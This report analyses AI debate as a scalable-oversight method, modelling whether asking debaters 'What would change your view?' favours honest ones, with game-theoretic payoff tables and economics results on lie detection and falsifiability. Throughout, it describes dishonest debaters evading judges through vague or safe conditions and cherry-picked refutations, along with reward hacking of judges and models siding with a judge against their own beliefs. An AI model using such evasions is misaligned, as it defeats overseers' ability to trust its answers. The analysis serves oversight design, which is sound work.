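# Does asking "What would change your view?" help or hurt honest debaters in AI debate?

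## The debate game and the question "What would change your view?"

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. Training then rewards the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor.

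*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A judge who could not have compared the two destinations from scratch can still settle a point about passport delivery.

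Whether such a game produces true answers depends on a hypothesis that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. OpenAI warned in its public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues still listed honesty at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy) as something a debate protocol has to deliver, and they did not think anyone could yet build a strong safety argument on their sketch.

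Experiments since then have been fairly encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, choosing the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a real gain but still not very far above a coin flip. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4 to 10 percent better with debate than with a single adviser arguing one side.

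Those studies used debaters without further training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model by having it play the debate game. In their version, one player solves a maths problem and a critic attacks the solution. If the solver gets a fraction r of the judge's votes, the critic receives 1 − r. Adding the critic made it harder for the solver to exploit the judge's mistakes, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Training strengthens whatever wins with the judge being used, so if truthful answers to a question that debaters may ask each other tend to lose, debaters will learn to stop giving them.

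### What the question is for

Some versions of debate include cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other. A natural question to ask about a claim is "What evidence would change your view?" In this report, "the probe" means that question, and a "condition" is the possible finding that the debater names in reply. No published paper appears to analyse how the probe affects a debater's incentives, so any verdict on it has to come from reasoning about the rules of the game, checked against results on related problems.

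Asking "What would change your view?" shows whether any evidence could count against a claim, and it gives the opponent something to test. The first purpose reflects an idea familiar from the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that scientific theories entail predictions that observation might show to be false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. The usual contrast is astrology. CCCOnline's *8.6 Falsification*, a chapter of an online college text, points out that an astrologer can word a forecast so loosely that any outcome seems to fit it.

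The second job addresses a problem that appeared as soon as people tried debate in free text. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that their team at OpenAI ran in 2019, in which humans played the debaters and argued over tricky physics questions. The debater defending the wrong answer could often avoid being precise. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, asked what "density varying" meant, and added a question of its own to play for time. Such debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team later added stricter rules, including cross-examination of separate copies of a debater to expose inconsistent answers. The probe is a simpler device aimed at the same evasion,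 since it asks the debater to commit to a specific answer.

People already ask each other this question in debates. In early 2014 the science broadcaster Bill Nye debated the creationist Ken Ham, and someone asked both men what, if anything, would change their minds. According to SCETV's transcript, Ham replied that he is a Christian and that no one will ever convince him that the word of God is not true. Nye said that one piece of evidence would be enough and gave several examples, including a fossil that had swum from one rock layer to another and evidence that the universe is not expanding. Salon (2014) summarized Ham's answer as "nothing" and contrasted it with Nye's readiness to change his mind "immediately".

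So the question served its first purpose well but had little chance to serve its second. Nye risked little by naming the fossil, because nobody in the hall was likely to produce one. In AI debate, the opponent is rewarded for winning and can use a named condition to decide where to look.

### Four answers about a congestion charge

Take an invented city that is deciding whether to keep its congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. One debater argues for keeping the charge and the other for scrapping it. The first debater claims that "the charge cut peak traffic by at least 10 percent", and the opponent puts the probe to that claim. Three possible replies are:

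- "If the city's counters show a fall under 5 percent." This is a checkable condition, meaning one that the judge or the opponent can find to hold or not hold within the debate's means. The city has traffic counters on its roads, and either side can quote the readings.
- "If drivers' underlying habits proved unchanged." This sounds like an answer, but nobody in the debate can check it. The debater hasn't said what an underlying habit is or which data would reveal one, and can square almost any counter reading with the claim afterwards.
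- "If traffic had doubled." Anyone can check this, and it almost certainly did not happen, whether or not the charge worked. A useless charge leaves traffic roughly where it was. Naming such a safe condition therefore risks nothing.

The fourth reply is "nothing would". Suppose the debater who wants to scrap the charge makes a separate claim, that it is unfair to poor drivers, and gives this reply when asked what would change its view. The reply may be honest, since a debater can accept every fact about who pays and how much and still think the charge is unfair. If the claim were about traffic volumes, the debater would be admitting by the same reply that evidence has no bearing on it. Buhl and colleagues excluded value judgements from the scope of their safety argument.

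The first reply uses a threshold of 5 percent, below the 10 percent in the claim, because counters miscount and traffic varies from month to month. A true cut of 10 percent may show up as 8, and a debater who had named "a fall under 10 percent" would then lose despite being right. However, the margin also means that if the charge cut traffic by only 7 percent, the claim would probably pass the test even though it is false.

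### The worry, and a first reply to it

Suppose the debater defending the traffic claim believes it and points to the counters. The opponent can then search for a month in which the fall was 4 percent, or a junction where traffic rose, and tell the judge that the debater has failed a test it chose itself. If the debater instead thinks the claim is false and talks about underlying habits, the opponent can complain that the answer is vague, but no counter reading can be used against it. A judge who knows little about traffic may even find "underlying habits" the more thoughtful reply.

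On this argument, the probe puts candid debaters at a disadvantage. A debater who gives a concrete answer can lose in a way that one who gives a vague answer can't, and in a zero-sum game each such loss is a win for the other side. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles, as is common in self-play. Training a model that way, with the probe in the game and a judge who lets vague answers pass, would reward it for no longer mentioning counters. The physics debates at OpenAI lend the worry some support, since evasion worked there against attentive people, but they don't show how often it would work against this question, where evasion is easier to spot.

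The worry is weaker when the claim is true, because the opponent is then likely to find evidence that supports it. If the charge really cut peak traffic by 12 percent, the counters will usually show a fall well above 5 percent, and an opponent that reports this honestly will help the other side. If the claim is false, the same counters will usually provide evidence against it. In the college text's example, saying that a white crow would refute "all crows are black" does not make a white crow exist. So if the claim is true and the condition is well chosen, the honest debater is at risk mainly from error.

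However, errors can do a lot of damage. A claim is refuted when a check reports that the named condition holds, and the refutation is false if the claim is true. Faulty counters can cause a false refutation, as can an opponent who quotes one bad month to a judge who never sees the other eleven. A condition that measures the wrong thing can also cause one. The traffic claim is about the charge's effect, but the counters record only the overall change in traffic. Suppose the city is growing, and traffic would have risen by 8 percent without the charge. A 10 percent cut from that higher level leaves traffic at 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 of its old volume, a fall of just under 3 percent. The condition holds, so the debater loses by its own test even though its claim is true. The debater could instead have named a comparison with similar streets outside the charging zone, if the data existed and the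 judge could follow the comparison.

The reply also doesn't address the answer "if traffic had doubled". That answer is concrete and the opponent can check it, but the debater's claim will survive the check even if the charge did nothing. A rule against false statements would allow the answer, because a doubling of traffic really would be a reason to drop the claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues more generally that even when the verdict is correct, debaters may keep some freedom over which true claims to present and how to frame them. The paper is concerned with hidden aims that a debater might pursue through that freedom, but a debater who chooses a safe condition is using it too.

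### An honest debater can be wrong

An honest debater defends the answer it believes is correct, and a dishonest debater defends an answer it believes is wrong, regardless of which answer is actually correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that earlier experiments mostly did not separate what a debater believes from what is correct. Those experiments used questions with known answers and treated the debater assigned the wrong answer as the liar, although lying also requires believing that the claim is false.

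To separate the two, Carro and colleagues first measured what four language models believed. They put 300 moral and other contested questions to each model five times, and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's stance, which left 145. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed, which is good news for honest debaters. But when the models could choose a side after reading a description of a judge with opposite leanings, they tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Irving and colleagues had considered it an advantage of debate that no debater has to lie, since each picks its own answer. The questions had no right answer, and the models had no debate training, so it's unclear how far either result applies to a dispute about traffic counts.

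The distinction changes what counts as the probe penalizing honesty. Suppose the debater defending the charge is honest and 80 percent sure that traffic fell by at least 10 percent. If its confidence is well founded, it is wrong about one such claim in five. When it is wrong by a wide margin, the traffic counters will probably show it and the debater will lose, but the judge will have learned what the probe was meant to reveal about traffic. In the other four cases, only a false refutation can hurt the debater on this question, and those are the losses that designers of the rules should worry about.

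The two kinds of loss are hard to tell apart during training. In both, a debater named a condition, the condition held, and the judge gave the reward to the opponent. The reward doesn't show what the debater believed, so a model could easily learn from its honest mistakes to be less specific, when it should have learned to be less sure. Irving and colleagues suggested a way to separate the two, at least for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Debaters would state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. A debater that says "80 percent" has already allowed for being wrong one time in five. They added that experiments would have to show whether such debates work, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

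## What the question costs each debater

A false refutation can make an honest debater lose a debate it would otherwise have won, but the question can also expose false claims. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends heavily on how the judge treats an answer that nobody can check. A small game allows a rough estimate of this effect.

### Concrete and vague answers as moves in a game

Suppose the debaters ask each other what would change their views on their main claims. A debater can answer concretely, by naming a condition that someone in the debate can check, or vaguely, by naming one that nobody in the debate can check. For simplicity, assume that the honest debater's claim is true and the dishonest debater's is false, which sets honest mistakes aside. Assume also that every concrete answer is a real test, which rules out safe conditions such as "if traffic had doubled".

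The numbers are invented:

- Without the probe, the honest debater wins 60 percent of debates.
- Opponents check half of the checkable conditions they hear.
- A check refutes a true claim 10 percent of the time and a false claim 60 percent of the time.

An honest debater who answers concretely therefore has a probability a = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 of being refuted. For a dishonest debater, the probability is b = 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. The two checks are independent. If they refute only one side's claim, that side loses. If they refute both claims or neither, the judge decides as if nobody had asked the question, and the honest side still has a 60 percent chance of winning.

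In the first case, the one behind the worry, the honest debater answers concretely and the dishonest one answers vaguely, so no check can refute the vague answer. The honest debater loses the 5 percent of debates in which a check falsely refutes its answer and wins 60 percent of the rest, for an overall win rate of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The question lowers the honest debater's win rate from 60 to 57 percent and raises the dishonest debater's by the same 3 points.

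If both debaters answer concretely, the checks refute only the dishonest side in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 percent of debates, and the honest debater wins all of these. The checks refute both sides in 1.5 percent of debates and neither side in 66.5 percent, and the honest debater wins 60 percent of this combined 68 percent. Its overall win rate is therefore 0.285 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.693. The question raises the honest debater's win rate by more than 9 points in this case, compared with a 3-point drop against a vague opponent.

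Unfortunately, the dishonest debater chooses which of these cases arises, and it will choose to be vague. The honest debater also has a reason to be vague. If it answered vaguely against a concrete opponent, it would win 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72 percent of the time instead of 69.3 percent, because it could still refute the other side without running any risk itself. So if the judge doesn't mind vagueness, each debater does better by being vague whatever the other does. Both end up vague, and the honest side wins its usual 60 percent.

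The 3-point loss falls on a debater that stays candid when candour isn't rewarded, perhaps because its developers trained it separately to give straight answers, or because debate training has only just begun. A debater that adapts fully avoids the loss by no longer naming conditions that would change its view, so the judge learns nothing from the question.

### How much the judge must mind vagueness

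A judge can change this by holding a vague answer against the debater who gives it. The vagueness discount, s, is the win probability that a debater loses for an uncheckable answer when its opponent's checkable one has survived. With the discount included, the honest debater's chances of winning are:

| | Dishonest debater concrete | Dishonest debater vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater concrete** | 0.693 | 0.95 × (0.60 + s) |
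| **Honest debater vague** | 0.30 + 0.70 × (0.60 − s) | 0.60 |

Against a vague opponent, the honest debater gains from a concrete answer if 0.95 × (0.60 + s) is more than 0.60, which requires a discount s above about 3.2 points. The threshold is low because the discount only has to offset a 5 percent risk of losing debates that the honest debater would otherwise win 60 percent of the time.

The dishonest debater risks much more by being concrete, so it takes a larger discount to make it give a concrete answer. When the honest debater is concrete, a vague answer from the dishonest debater leaves the honest side with 0.95 × (0.60 + s), and a concrete answer leaves it with 0.693. The dishonest debater wants the smaller of the two, so it switches to a concrete answer once s passes about 12.9 points.

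With a discount below 3.2 points, then, both debaters give vague answers and the honest one wins 60 percent of debates. Between 3.2 and 13 points, only the dishonest debater is vague, and each extra point helps the honest one. At 8 points, for example, the honest debater wins 0.95 × 0.68 = 64.6 percent. Above 13 points, both give concrete answers and the honest debater wins 69.3 percent. Raising the discount further has no effect, because neither debater gives a vague answer.

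With these numbers, a judge doesn't have to penalise vague answers heavily for the probe to favour honesty. But the numbers favour the honest debater, because checks seldom refute true claims and the judge starts out right only 60 percent of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### When two concrete answers help

When both debaters give concrete answers, checking those answers refutes exactly one debater in 32 percent of debates. That debater is the dishonest one in 28.5 percent of debates and the honest one in the other 3.5 percent, so a lone refutation identifies the right winner 89 percent of the time. In about a third of debates, the question in effect replaces a judge who is right 60 percent of the time with a test that is right 89 percent of the time.

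The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let w be the base rate, the honest side's chance of winning without the probe. Two concrete answers help the honest side if

(1 − a)b + [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]w > w.

Collecting terms gives (1 − a)b(1 − w) > a(1 − b)w. Writing odds(x) for x/(1 − x), this becomes

odds(b) / odds(a) > w / (1 − w).

In the example, odds(b) is 0.43 and odds(a) is 0.053, so the left side is about 8.1. The right side is 1.5, so the condition holds easily. It would fail if the honest side already won more than 89 percent of debates. That figure is plausible, since GPT-5.2 was right in 90.4 percent of cases after reading a debate in the experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues. With a judge that good and the checks in the example, two concrete answers would lower the honest side's share of wins slightly, to 90.0 percent.

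The loss comes from the rule that a single refutation settles the debate. A judge who knew how often checks go wrong could instead treat the refutation as one more piece of evidence and overrule it when the rest of the debate pointed firmly the other way. A strong judge should probably be allowed to do this.

False refutations do damage well before the condition fails. In the next table, the chance that a check refutes a true claim rises while everything else in the example stays fixed.

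| Chance that a check refutes a true claim | Honest side wins, both concrete | Honest side wins, concrete against vague, no discount | Discount above which the honest side is concrete | Discount above which the dishonest side is concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.3% | 57.0% | 3.2 points | 12.9 points |
| 20% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 6.7 points | 14.0 points |
| 30% | 63.9% | 51.0% | 10.6 points | 15.2 points |
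| 40% | 61.2% | 48.0% | 15.0 points | 16.5 points |

At 40 percent, the judge has to take 15 points off a vague answer before candour becomes worthwhile, and the honest side gains at most 1.2 points from two concrete answers. The gain disappears at about 44 percent. At 50 percent, a judge who takes more than about 20 points off a vague answer forces both sides to be concrete, which leaves the honest side with 58.5 percent. The probe then hurts the honest side because the judge insists on concrete answers.

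A badly chosen condition can easily produce such rates. In the growing city described earlier, where rising traffic hid most of the charge's effect, every accurate check of the condition "a fall under 5 percent" would refute the true claim. If a is 0.5, the honest side would win only 45 percent of debates in which both sides answered concretely.

### What a judge can infer from a vague answer

So far, the discount has been a parameter set from outside. A real judge infers what vagueness means from how debaters behave.

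A judge is justified in discounting a vague answer somewhat even if vagueness is no sign of dishonesty. A true claim survives the probe 95 percent of the time and a false claim 70 percent of the time, so survival favours truth by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36 to 1. Suppose the 60 percent is the judge's own probability that the honest side is right, and each debater's reward is the judge's probability for its side. If the honest side's concrete answer survives against a vague one, the odds that the honest side is right rise from 1.5 to about 2.04, or 67 percent. If the dishonest side's concrete answer survives against a vague one, the honest side's probability falls to 52.5 percent. In both cases the vague debater loses about 7 points only because its opponent's answer was tested and its own was not, and that loss by itself is enough to make an honest debater prefer a concrete answer.

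With a discount between 3.2 and 13 points, every honest debater answers concretely and every dishonest one answers vaguely. A judge who learned this from experience would rule against the vague side every time, instead of applying a discount of only 7 or 10 points. It would even disregard a refutation of the concrete side, since that refutation would have to be false. So this middle range can last only if the judge learns slowly or a rule fixes its response in advance.

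Once the discount passes 13 points, dishonest debaters switch to concrete answers. If honest debaters never had a reason to be vague, the judge would treat any vague answer as proof of dishonesty, nobody would give one, and the honest side would win 69.3 percent of the time.

Honest debaters sometimes have innocent reasons for being vague, however. The city may have no counters on the streets in question. Suppose one honest debater in five has no checkable condition to name. If all dishonest debaters gave concrete answers, only honest debaters would be vague, and the judge would stop penalizing vague answers. Dishonest debaters would then have reason to be vague again, and if too many were, the judge would raise the discount. The process settles where dishonest debaters do equally well with either answer, which happens here at a discount of about 13.6 points. Each dishonest debater is then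 vague some of the time and concrete the rest, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

At that point an honest debater with a checkable condition wins between 69 and 70 percent of debates. One without a checkable condition wins between 60 and 62.5 percent, depending on what its opponent does. That is no worse than it would have done without the probe.

### When checking takes effort

Checking also takes resources, which is a separate reason for mixing. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) analyzes the theory behind an interviewing method that treats checkable details as a sign of truthfulness. The model has one speaker, a suspect who knows whether they are guilty and wants an acquittal. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and starts with some belief about whether the suspect is innocent.

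The suspect makes either a precise statement or a vague one. The judge then convicts, acquits, or checks the statement first, which lowers the judge's utility by c. A check on a precise statement gives the right result with probability r, which is above one half but below one, and a check on a vague statement is less reliable. If the judge convicts after a failed check, the suspect suffers an extra penalty, π, for obstructing the investigation. Inventing a detailed lie may also take mental effort, λ.

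Ioannidis and colleagues define vagueness by what a check could reveal, so even a clear statement can be vague. "I was home alone sleeping in my bed" counts as vague because it is hard to check, and "I was on planet earth" counts because it is true of everybody. The answer "if traffic had doubled" would also count as vague.

In the published model, the innocent suspect always makes a precise statement, so the judge convicts anyone who is vague. If every guilty suspect were vague, a precise statement would prove innocence and the judge would acquit without checking it. A guilty suspect could then go free by making up an alibi. If every guilty suspect made up an alibi, the judge would often find it worthwhile to check. But if the extra penalty is large enough, a guilty suspect who is certain to be checked would rather be vague and accept an ordinary conviction.

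The outcome is what economists call a partially pooling equilibrium. Guilty suspects sometimes imitate the innocent with a precise statement and sometimes stay vague, while the judge checks some precise statements and accepts the rest. If the judge minds both kinds of wrong verdict equally, and β is its initial probability of innocence, a guilty suspect is precise with probability

p = [β / (1 − β)] × [(1 − r + c) / (r − c)].

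If a judge starts at 50 percent, checks are 80 percent accurate, a correct verdict is worth 1, and each check subtracts 0.1, the formula gives p = 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent. At that rate, 70 percent of the people who make precise statements are innocent. The judge can acquit them all and be right 70 percent of the time, or check them all and be right 80 percent of the time, less the 0.1 for each check. Both options are worth 0.7 on average, so the judge is willing to check only some of the time.

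The guilty suspect must also be indifferent, and this fixes how often the judge checks. If inventing an alibi takes no effort, the judge checks a precise statement with probability 1/[r(1 + π)]. Putting different values into these formulas shows which changes help:

| Accuracy of checks | Extra penalty | Guilty suspects who are precise | Precise statements the judge checks | Judge's payoff | Innocent suspect's payoff |
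|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 43% | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 43% | 63% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 25% | 74% | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Doubling the penalty does not change how often guilty suspects lie, because the judge responds by checking less often, which cancels the deterrent effect. Innocent suspects don't gain either, since they are checked less often but lose more when a check is wrong. More accurate checks do reduce lying. When a check tells the judge more, it takes fewer lies to make the judge unwilling to acquit without one, so guilty suspects have to lie less often to be acquitted unchecked.

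The penalty, π, must still be large enough. Ioannidis and colleagues show that the threat of checks keeps guilty suspects from always lying only if λ > 1 − r(1 + π), where λ is mental effort and r is accuracy. With no mental effort and 80 percent accuracy, π must exceed 0.25. Below that, a guilty suspect prefers to lie even when the judge checks every statement, because a one-in-five chance of escape is better than certain conviction.

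In debate, a refuted debater loses, and normally nothing is worse than losing. A debater that expects to lose for being vague therefore has no reason not to bluff with a concrete answer. In the model, λ and π are then both zero, and the condition fails for any imperfect check. The same happened in the earlier game, where a judge who punished vagueness heavily drove every dishonest debater to answer concretely. The judge can still benefit from the results of the checks, but no longer from whether a debater answers vaguely or concretely.

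Designers could add a penalty by taking extra reward away from a debater whose condition turns out to hold, but better checks seem safer. In a zero-sum game, the opponent would receive whatever that debater lost, which would give a dishonest opponent a stronger motive to look for false refutations. This problem doesn't arise in the suspect model, because the judge there gains nothing from convicting an innocent person.

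### How both sides can get stuck on vagueness

Assuming that innocent suspects are always precise simplifies the model, but it leaves out half of the problem in debate, which is whether honest debaters will be precise. In *Lie detection*, an earlier version of the model, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) let the innocent suspect choose too. They found that, whatever the judge initially believes, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of suspect are vague. It depends on the judge believing that anyone who made a precise statement would be guilty. Since nobody makes one, the judge never sees evidence against that belief.

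Ioannidis and colleagues consider the equilibrium with precise statements more plausible when the judge's initial belief is not already enough for an acquittal. An innocent suspect would then want to stand out, and the judge should understand that. If a vague statement already brings acquittal, the innocent suspect has no such reason to be precise. People who need to stand out may well reason their way to precise statements. It is less obvious that training would lead a model to them, since a model learns from answers it has tried. If debaters become vague early, while the discount is still below 3.2 points, the judge will see few concrete answers and have little chance to learn what they are worth. One remedy would be to deliberately include concrete answers in the training data until the judge has learned to value them.

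A rule against penalising vagueness would make matters worse in some debates. Ioannidis and colleagues also examined the right to silence, under which a court may not treat silence as evidence of guilt. If the judge is already inclined to acquit and independent investigation isn't worthwhile, a guilty suspect can stay silent and go free. If the judge is less sure, the judge has to investigate without a lead from the suspect. The right does help innocent suspects, who can stay silent rather than risk a faulty check contradicting a true statement. Similar protection would help an honest debater that has no checkable condition to offer, but it would also help every dishonest debater that had already won the judge over by other means.

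The opposite extreme is what economists call a disclosure game, where checks take no effort and are always accurate. Ioannidis and colleagues note that the speaker in such a game ends up revealing everything, because a sceptical listener holds any omission against the speaker. A debate moves towards this extreme as its checks get easier and more accurate, but with the error rates in the earlier table it is still some way from it.

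### Vague answers from truthful speakers

A judge who has learned to distrust vagueness can make mistakes even without a rule restraining it. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, studied a speaker whose true situation is a point on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the quality of a seller's product. The seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, while the buyer wants it to be accurate. The buyer can pay to learn whether the seller's claim is true, but this doesn't reveal the exact quality.

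When all qualities are equally likely, the best equilibrium for the buyer divides sellers into three groups. Sellers with the best products make precise, truthful claims. Those with the worst products lie by copying these claims, some of which the buyer inspects. Sellers in the middle make a vague but truthful claim, which the buyer never inspects.

An example in the paper shows why the middle group doesn't exaggerate. Sellers with quality above 1/2 truthfully claim to be in the top half, and sellers below 1/4 falsely claim the same. Sellers between 1/4 and 1/2 truthfully report that range, so the buyer estimates their quality at its average, 3/8. If the buyer doesn't inspect a top-half claim, the estimate is 13/24, or about 0.54, because some of those claims are lies. If an inspection shows the claim is false, the estimate drops to 1/8. When sellers care only about their average estimate,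 the buyer needs to inspect 40 percent of top-half claims to keep the middle group from exaggerating. A false claim then leads to an average estimate of 0.6 × 13/24 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 3/8, the same as the truthful one.

The arrangement depends on moderate claims being able to earn moderate rewards. When a debate ends only in a win or a loss, a debater with a moderately good case has little to gain by sounding moderate. If debaters are instead scored by the probability the judge assigns to their side, a true but cautious answer can earn an intermediate score. A judge who treated every such answer as a lie would then punish debaters for describing weak evidence accurately.

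Sadakane and Tam also found that in the buyer's best equilibrium, the information from inspections is worth only what the inspections cost. The buyer's entire gain comes from claims that sellers don't dare to make. The partially pooling equilibrium in the suspect model has the same property. Counting the lies that checks uncover would therefore miss most of the checks' benefit.

### Better detection can bring more lies

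Such a count can also mislead in the other direction. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) analyses a speaker who lies more as detection improves. In the paper's example, politicians always want a war, while voters want one only if it is good for them. Politicians commit in advance to how often they will lie, and voters know the rate. Some fraction of the lies is then detected automatically.

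Suppose that war is good in one case out of three and that voters will support it if they are at least 50 percent sure it is good. Without detection, the politicians tell the truth when war is good and lie half of the time when it is bad. Their claims that war is good are then true half of the time, which is just enough to win support. If detection exposes a quarter of all lies, an unexposed claim becomes more credible, so the politicians can lie in two thirds of the bad cases and still win support. If it exposes half of all lies, they lie in every bad case.

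The share of bad cases in which a lie gets through is 1/2 each time: 1/2, then 2/3 × 3/4, then 1 × 1/2. The voters gain nothing until detection exposes more than half of all lies. But the share of bad cases in which they catch a lie rises from 0 to 1/6 to 1/2, so anyone counting exposed lies would think the voters had made great progress.

In the suspect model, better checks made guilty people lie less. The result differs from the war example because the set-ups differ. Guilty suspects can be vague, face an extra penalty if their claim fails a check, and can't commit in advance to how often they lie. In the basic version of the war example, politicians must say that the war is good or that it is bad, and if they are exposed, they lose only the voters' support in that case.

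Debate training has features of both. Debaters can be vague, and during training each side adapts to the other, as in the suspect model. But once developers stop training a debater, its habits are fixed, and a judge who has seen many of its debates will know roughly how often its concrete answers are bluffs, which is fairly close to commitment. Min and Ederer show that when a speaker's commitment holds only some of the time, better detection can even leave the listener worse off, because unexposed claims become credible enough for the speaker to exploit. So a modest improvement in checking may not improve verdicts, and finding out requires measuring the verdicts themselves.

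### An opponent who chooses what to attack

All of these models have a single speaker, and the listener either does the checking or receives the results automatically. In debate, an opponent who knows the subject and wants to win does the checking. A judge who trusts concrete answers may stop checking them, and liars can exploit this. Debate avoids this problem because an opponent gains from refuting an answer however much the judge trusts it.

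In the original game, opponents checked half of all conditions, regardless of the likely result. Suppose instead that both debaters know beforehand which conditions a check will confirm, and always check those. The chances of refutation double, to a = 0.10 and b = 0.60. If both sides are concrete, the honest debater now wins 79.2 percent of the time instead of 69.3. But a concrete answer is also riskier for the dishonest debater, which stays vague until the discount reaches 28 points. For the honest debater, the discount must reach 6.7 points, up from 3.2, before a concrete answer improves its chances.

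The judge also has more reason to penalise vagueness, provided it knows that the opponent checked the conditions in the debater's answer. An opponent who finds that a condition doesn't hold has no motive to say so, which makes its silence evidence for the debater's claim. A true claim now escapes attack 90 percent of the time and a false one 40 percent, so the absence of an attack favours truth by 2.25 to 1. On the reading used earlier, this alone lifts an honest debater with a concrete answer from 60 to 77 percent against a vague opponent, a 17-point discount for vagueness. The judge would miss this evidence if it assumed that nobody had checked.

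Helping the opponent aim becomes dangerous when the opponent can choose among several readings of the same condition, as the dishonest opponent who quotes one bad month does. Suppose this opponent always checks, can look at three months, and needs the condition to hold in only one. If the months are independent, the chance of a false refutation rises from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent, and the chance of refuting a false claim rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 percent. If both sides gave concrete conditions, the honest one would win 86 percent of debates, more than in any case so far.

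The dishonest debater will stay vague however heavily the judge discounts vague answers. Even if the judge ruled against it every time the honest debater's condition survived, vagueness would win it the 27.1 percent of debates in which its search produced a false refutation, while a concrete answer would win it only 14 percent. The honest debater gains from a concrete answer only if the discount is more than 22 points. If the judge ignores vagueness, a concrete answer lowers the honest debater's share of wins to 43.7 percent. A condition that names the months and the counters in advance, such as "if the average fall from January to June was under 5 percent", removes most of the dishonest debater's room to search for a false refutation.

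## Which conditions should count as an answer

The small game assumed that every concrete answer was a real test. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can avoid both vagueness and risk by naming a safe condition, such as "if traffic had doubled". Its answer isn't vague, so the judge's vagueness discount has no effect, however large it is. With the earlier numbers, an honest debater that names a real test while its opponent names a safe condition wins 57 percent of debates instead of 60, and it would do better to name a safe condition too.

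A rule that only requires conditions to be checkable therefore achieves very little. Economists reached a similar conclusion about Popper's falsifiability criterion when they studied experts who care more about passing a test than about being right.

### Paying an expert to rule something out

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) imagine a tester who hires an expert to produce a theory but can't tell whether the expert knows anything. The tester takes Popper's advice and accepts only falsifiable theories, meaning those that declare some outcome impossible. The expert gets a reward worth u for such a theory and pays a fine worth d if the "impossible" outcome occurs. The tester hopes the fine will keep ignorant experts away.

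Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 working paper shows why it doesn't, using an urn that holds balls of up to n colours. The expert must declare one colour impossible, and then the tester draws a ball. An informed expert has looked inside and names the rarest colour. That colour makes up at most 1/n of the balls, so the expert can expect at least u − d/n, and exactly that much if all n colours are equally common. For every informed expert to accept the contract, u must therefore be at least d/n.

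An ignorant expert can name a colour at random. Whatever ball the tester draws, there is a 1/n chance that the expert named its colour, so the expected payoff is again u − d/n. So the ignorant expert will accept any contract that every informed expert would accept. With ten colours, a reward of 100 and a fine of 900, the ignorant expert makes 10 on average, whatever is in the urn.

The choice's randomness matters because an expert who simply said "red" might face an urn full of red balls, and a very pessimistic expert would turn the contract down for that reason. No urn is especially bad for a random choice, so even the pessimist accepts. Asking the expert to name more impossible colours doesn't help either. With three colours out of ten, a random choice fails 30 percent of the time, but so does an informed expert facing equally common colours.

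Olszewski and Sandroni prove that even a long series of observations need not expose an ignorant expert. Suppose the tester records heads or tails every day, for ever, and wants a theory that always rules out something still to come. The expert picks a random sequence of ten results and predicts that the first ten days will not match it exactly. The expert then rules out a random sequence of eleven for the next eleven days, a random sequence of twelve for the twelve days after that, and so on. The chance that the theory ever fails is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, which adds up to 1/512, or about 0.2 percent. If the fine is so large that this is still too risky, the expert starts with longer sequences.

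"If traffic had doubled" is a crude version of the same trick, because it rules out something that was never likely to happen.

### Rewards for survival and fines for failure

Olszewski and Sandroni then ask whether a more sophisticated contract could do better. Under a verification contract, the expert can only gain once data arrive, while under a refutation contract the expert can only lose. In both kinds, money may also change hands at the start. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if informed experts accept a verification contract, so will ignorant ones. They also show that under such a contract, an expert who could become informed at a small cost would choose not to, because a randomly chosen theory does almost as well.

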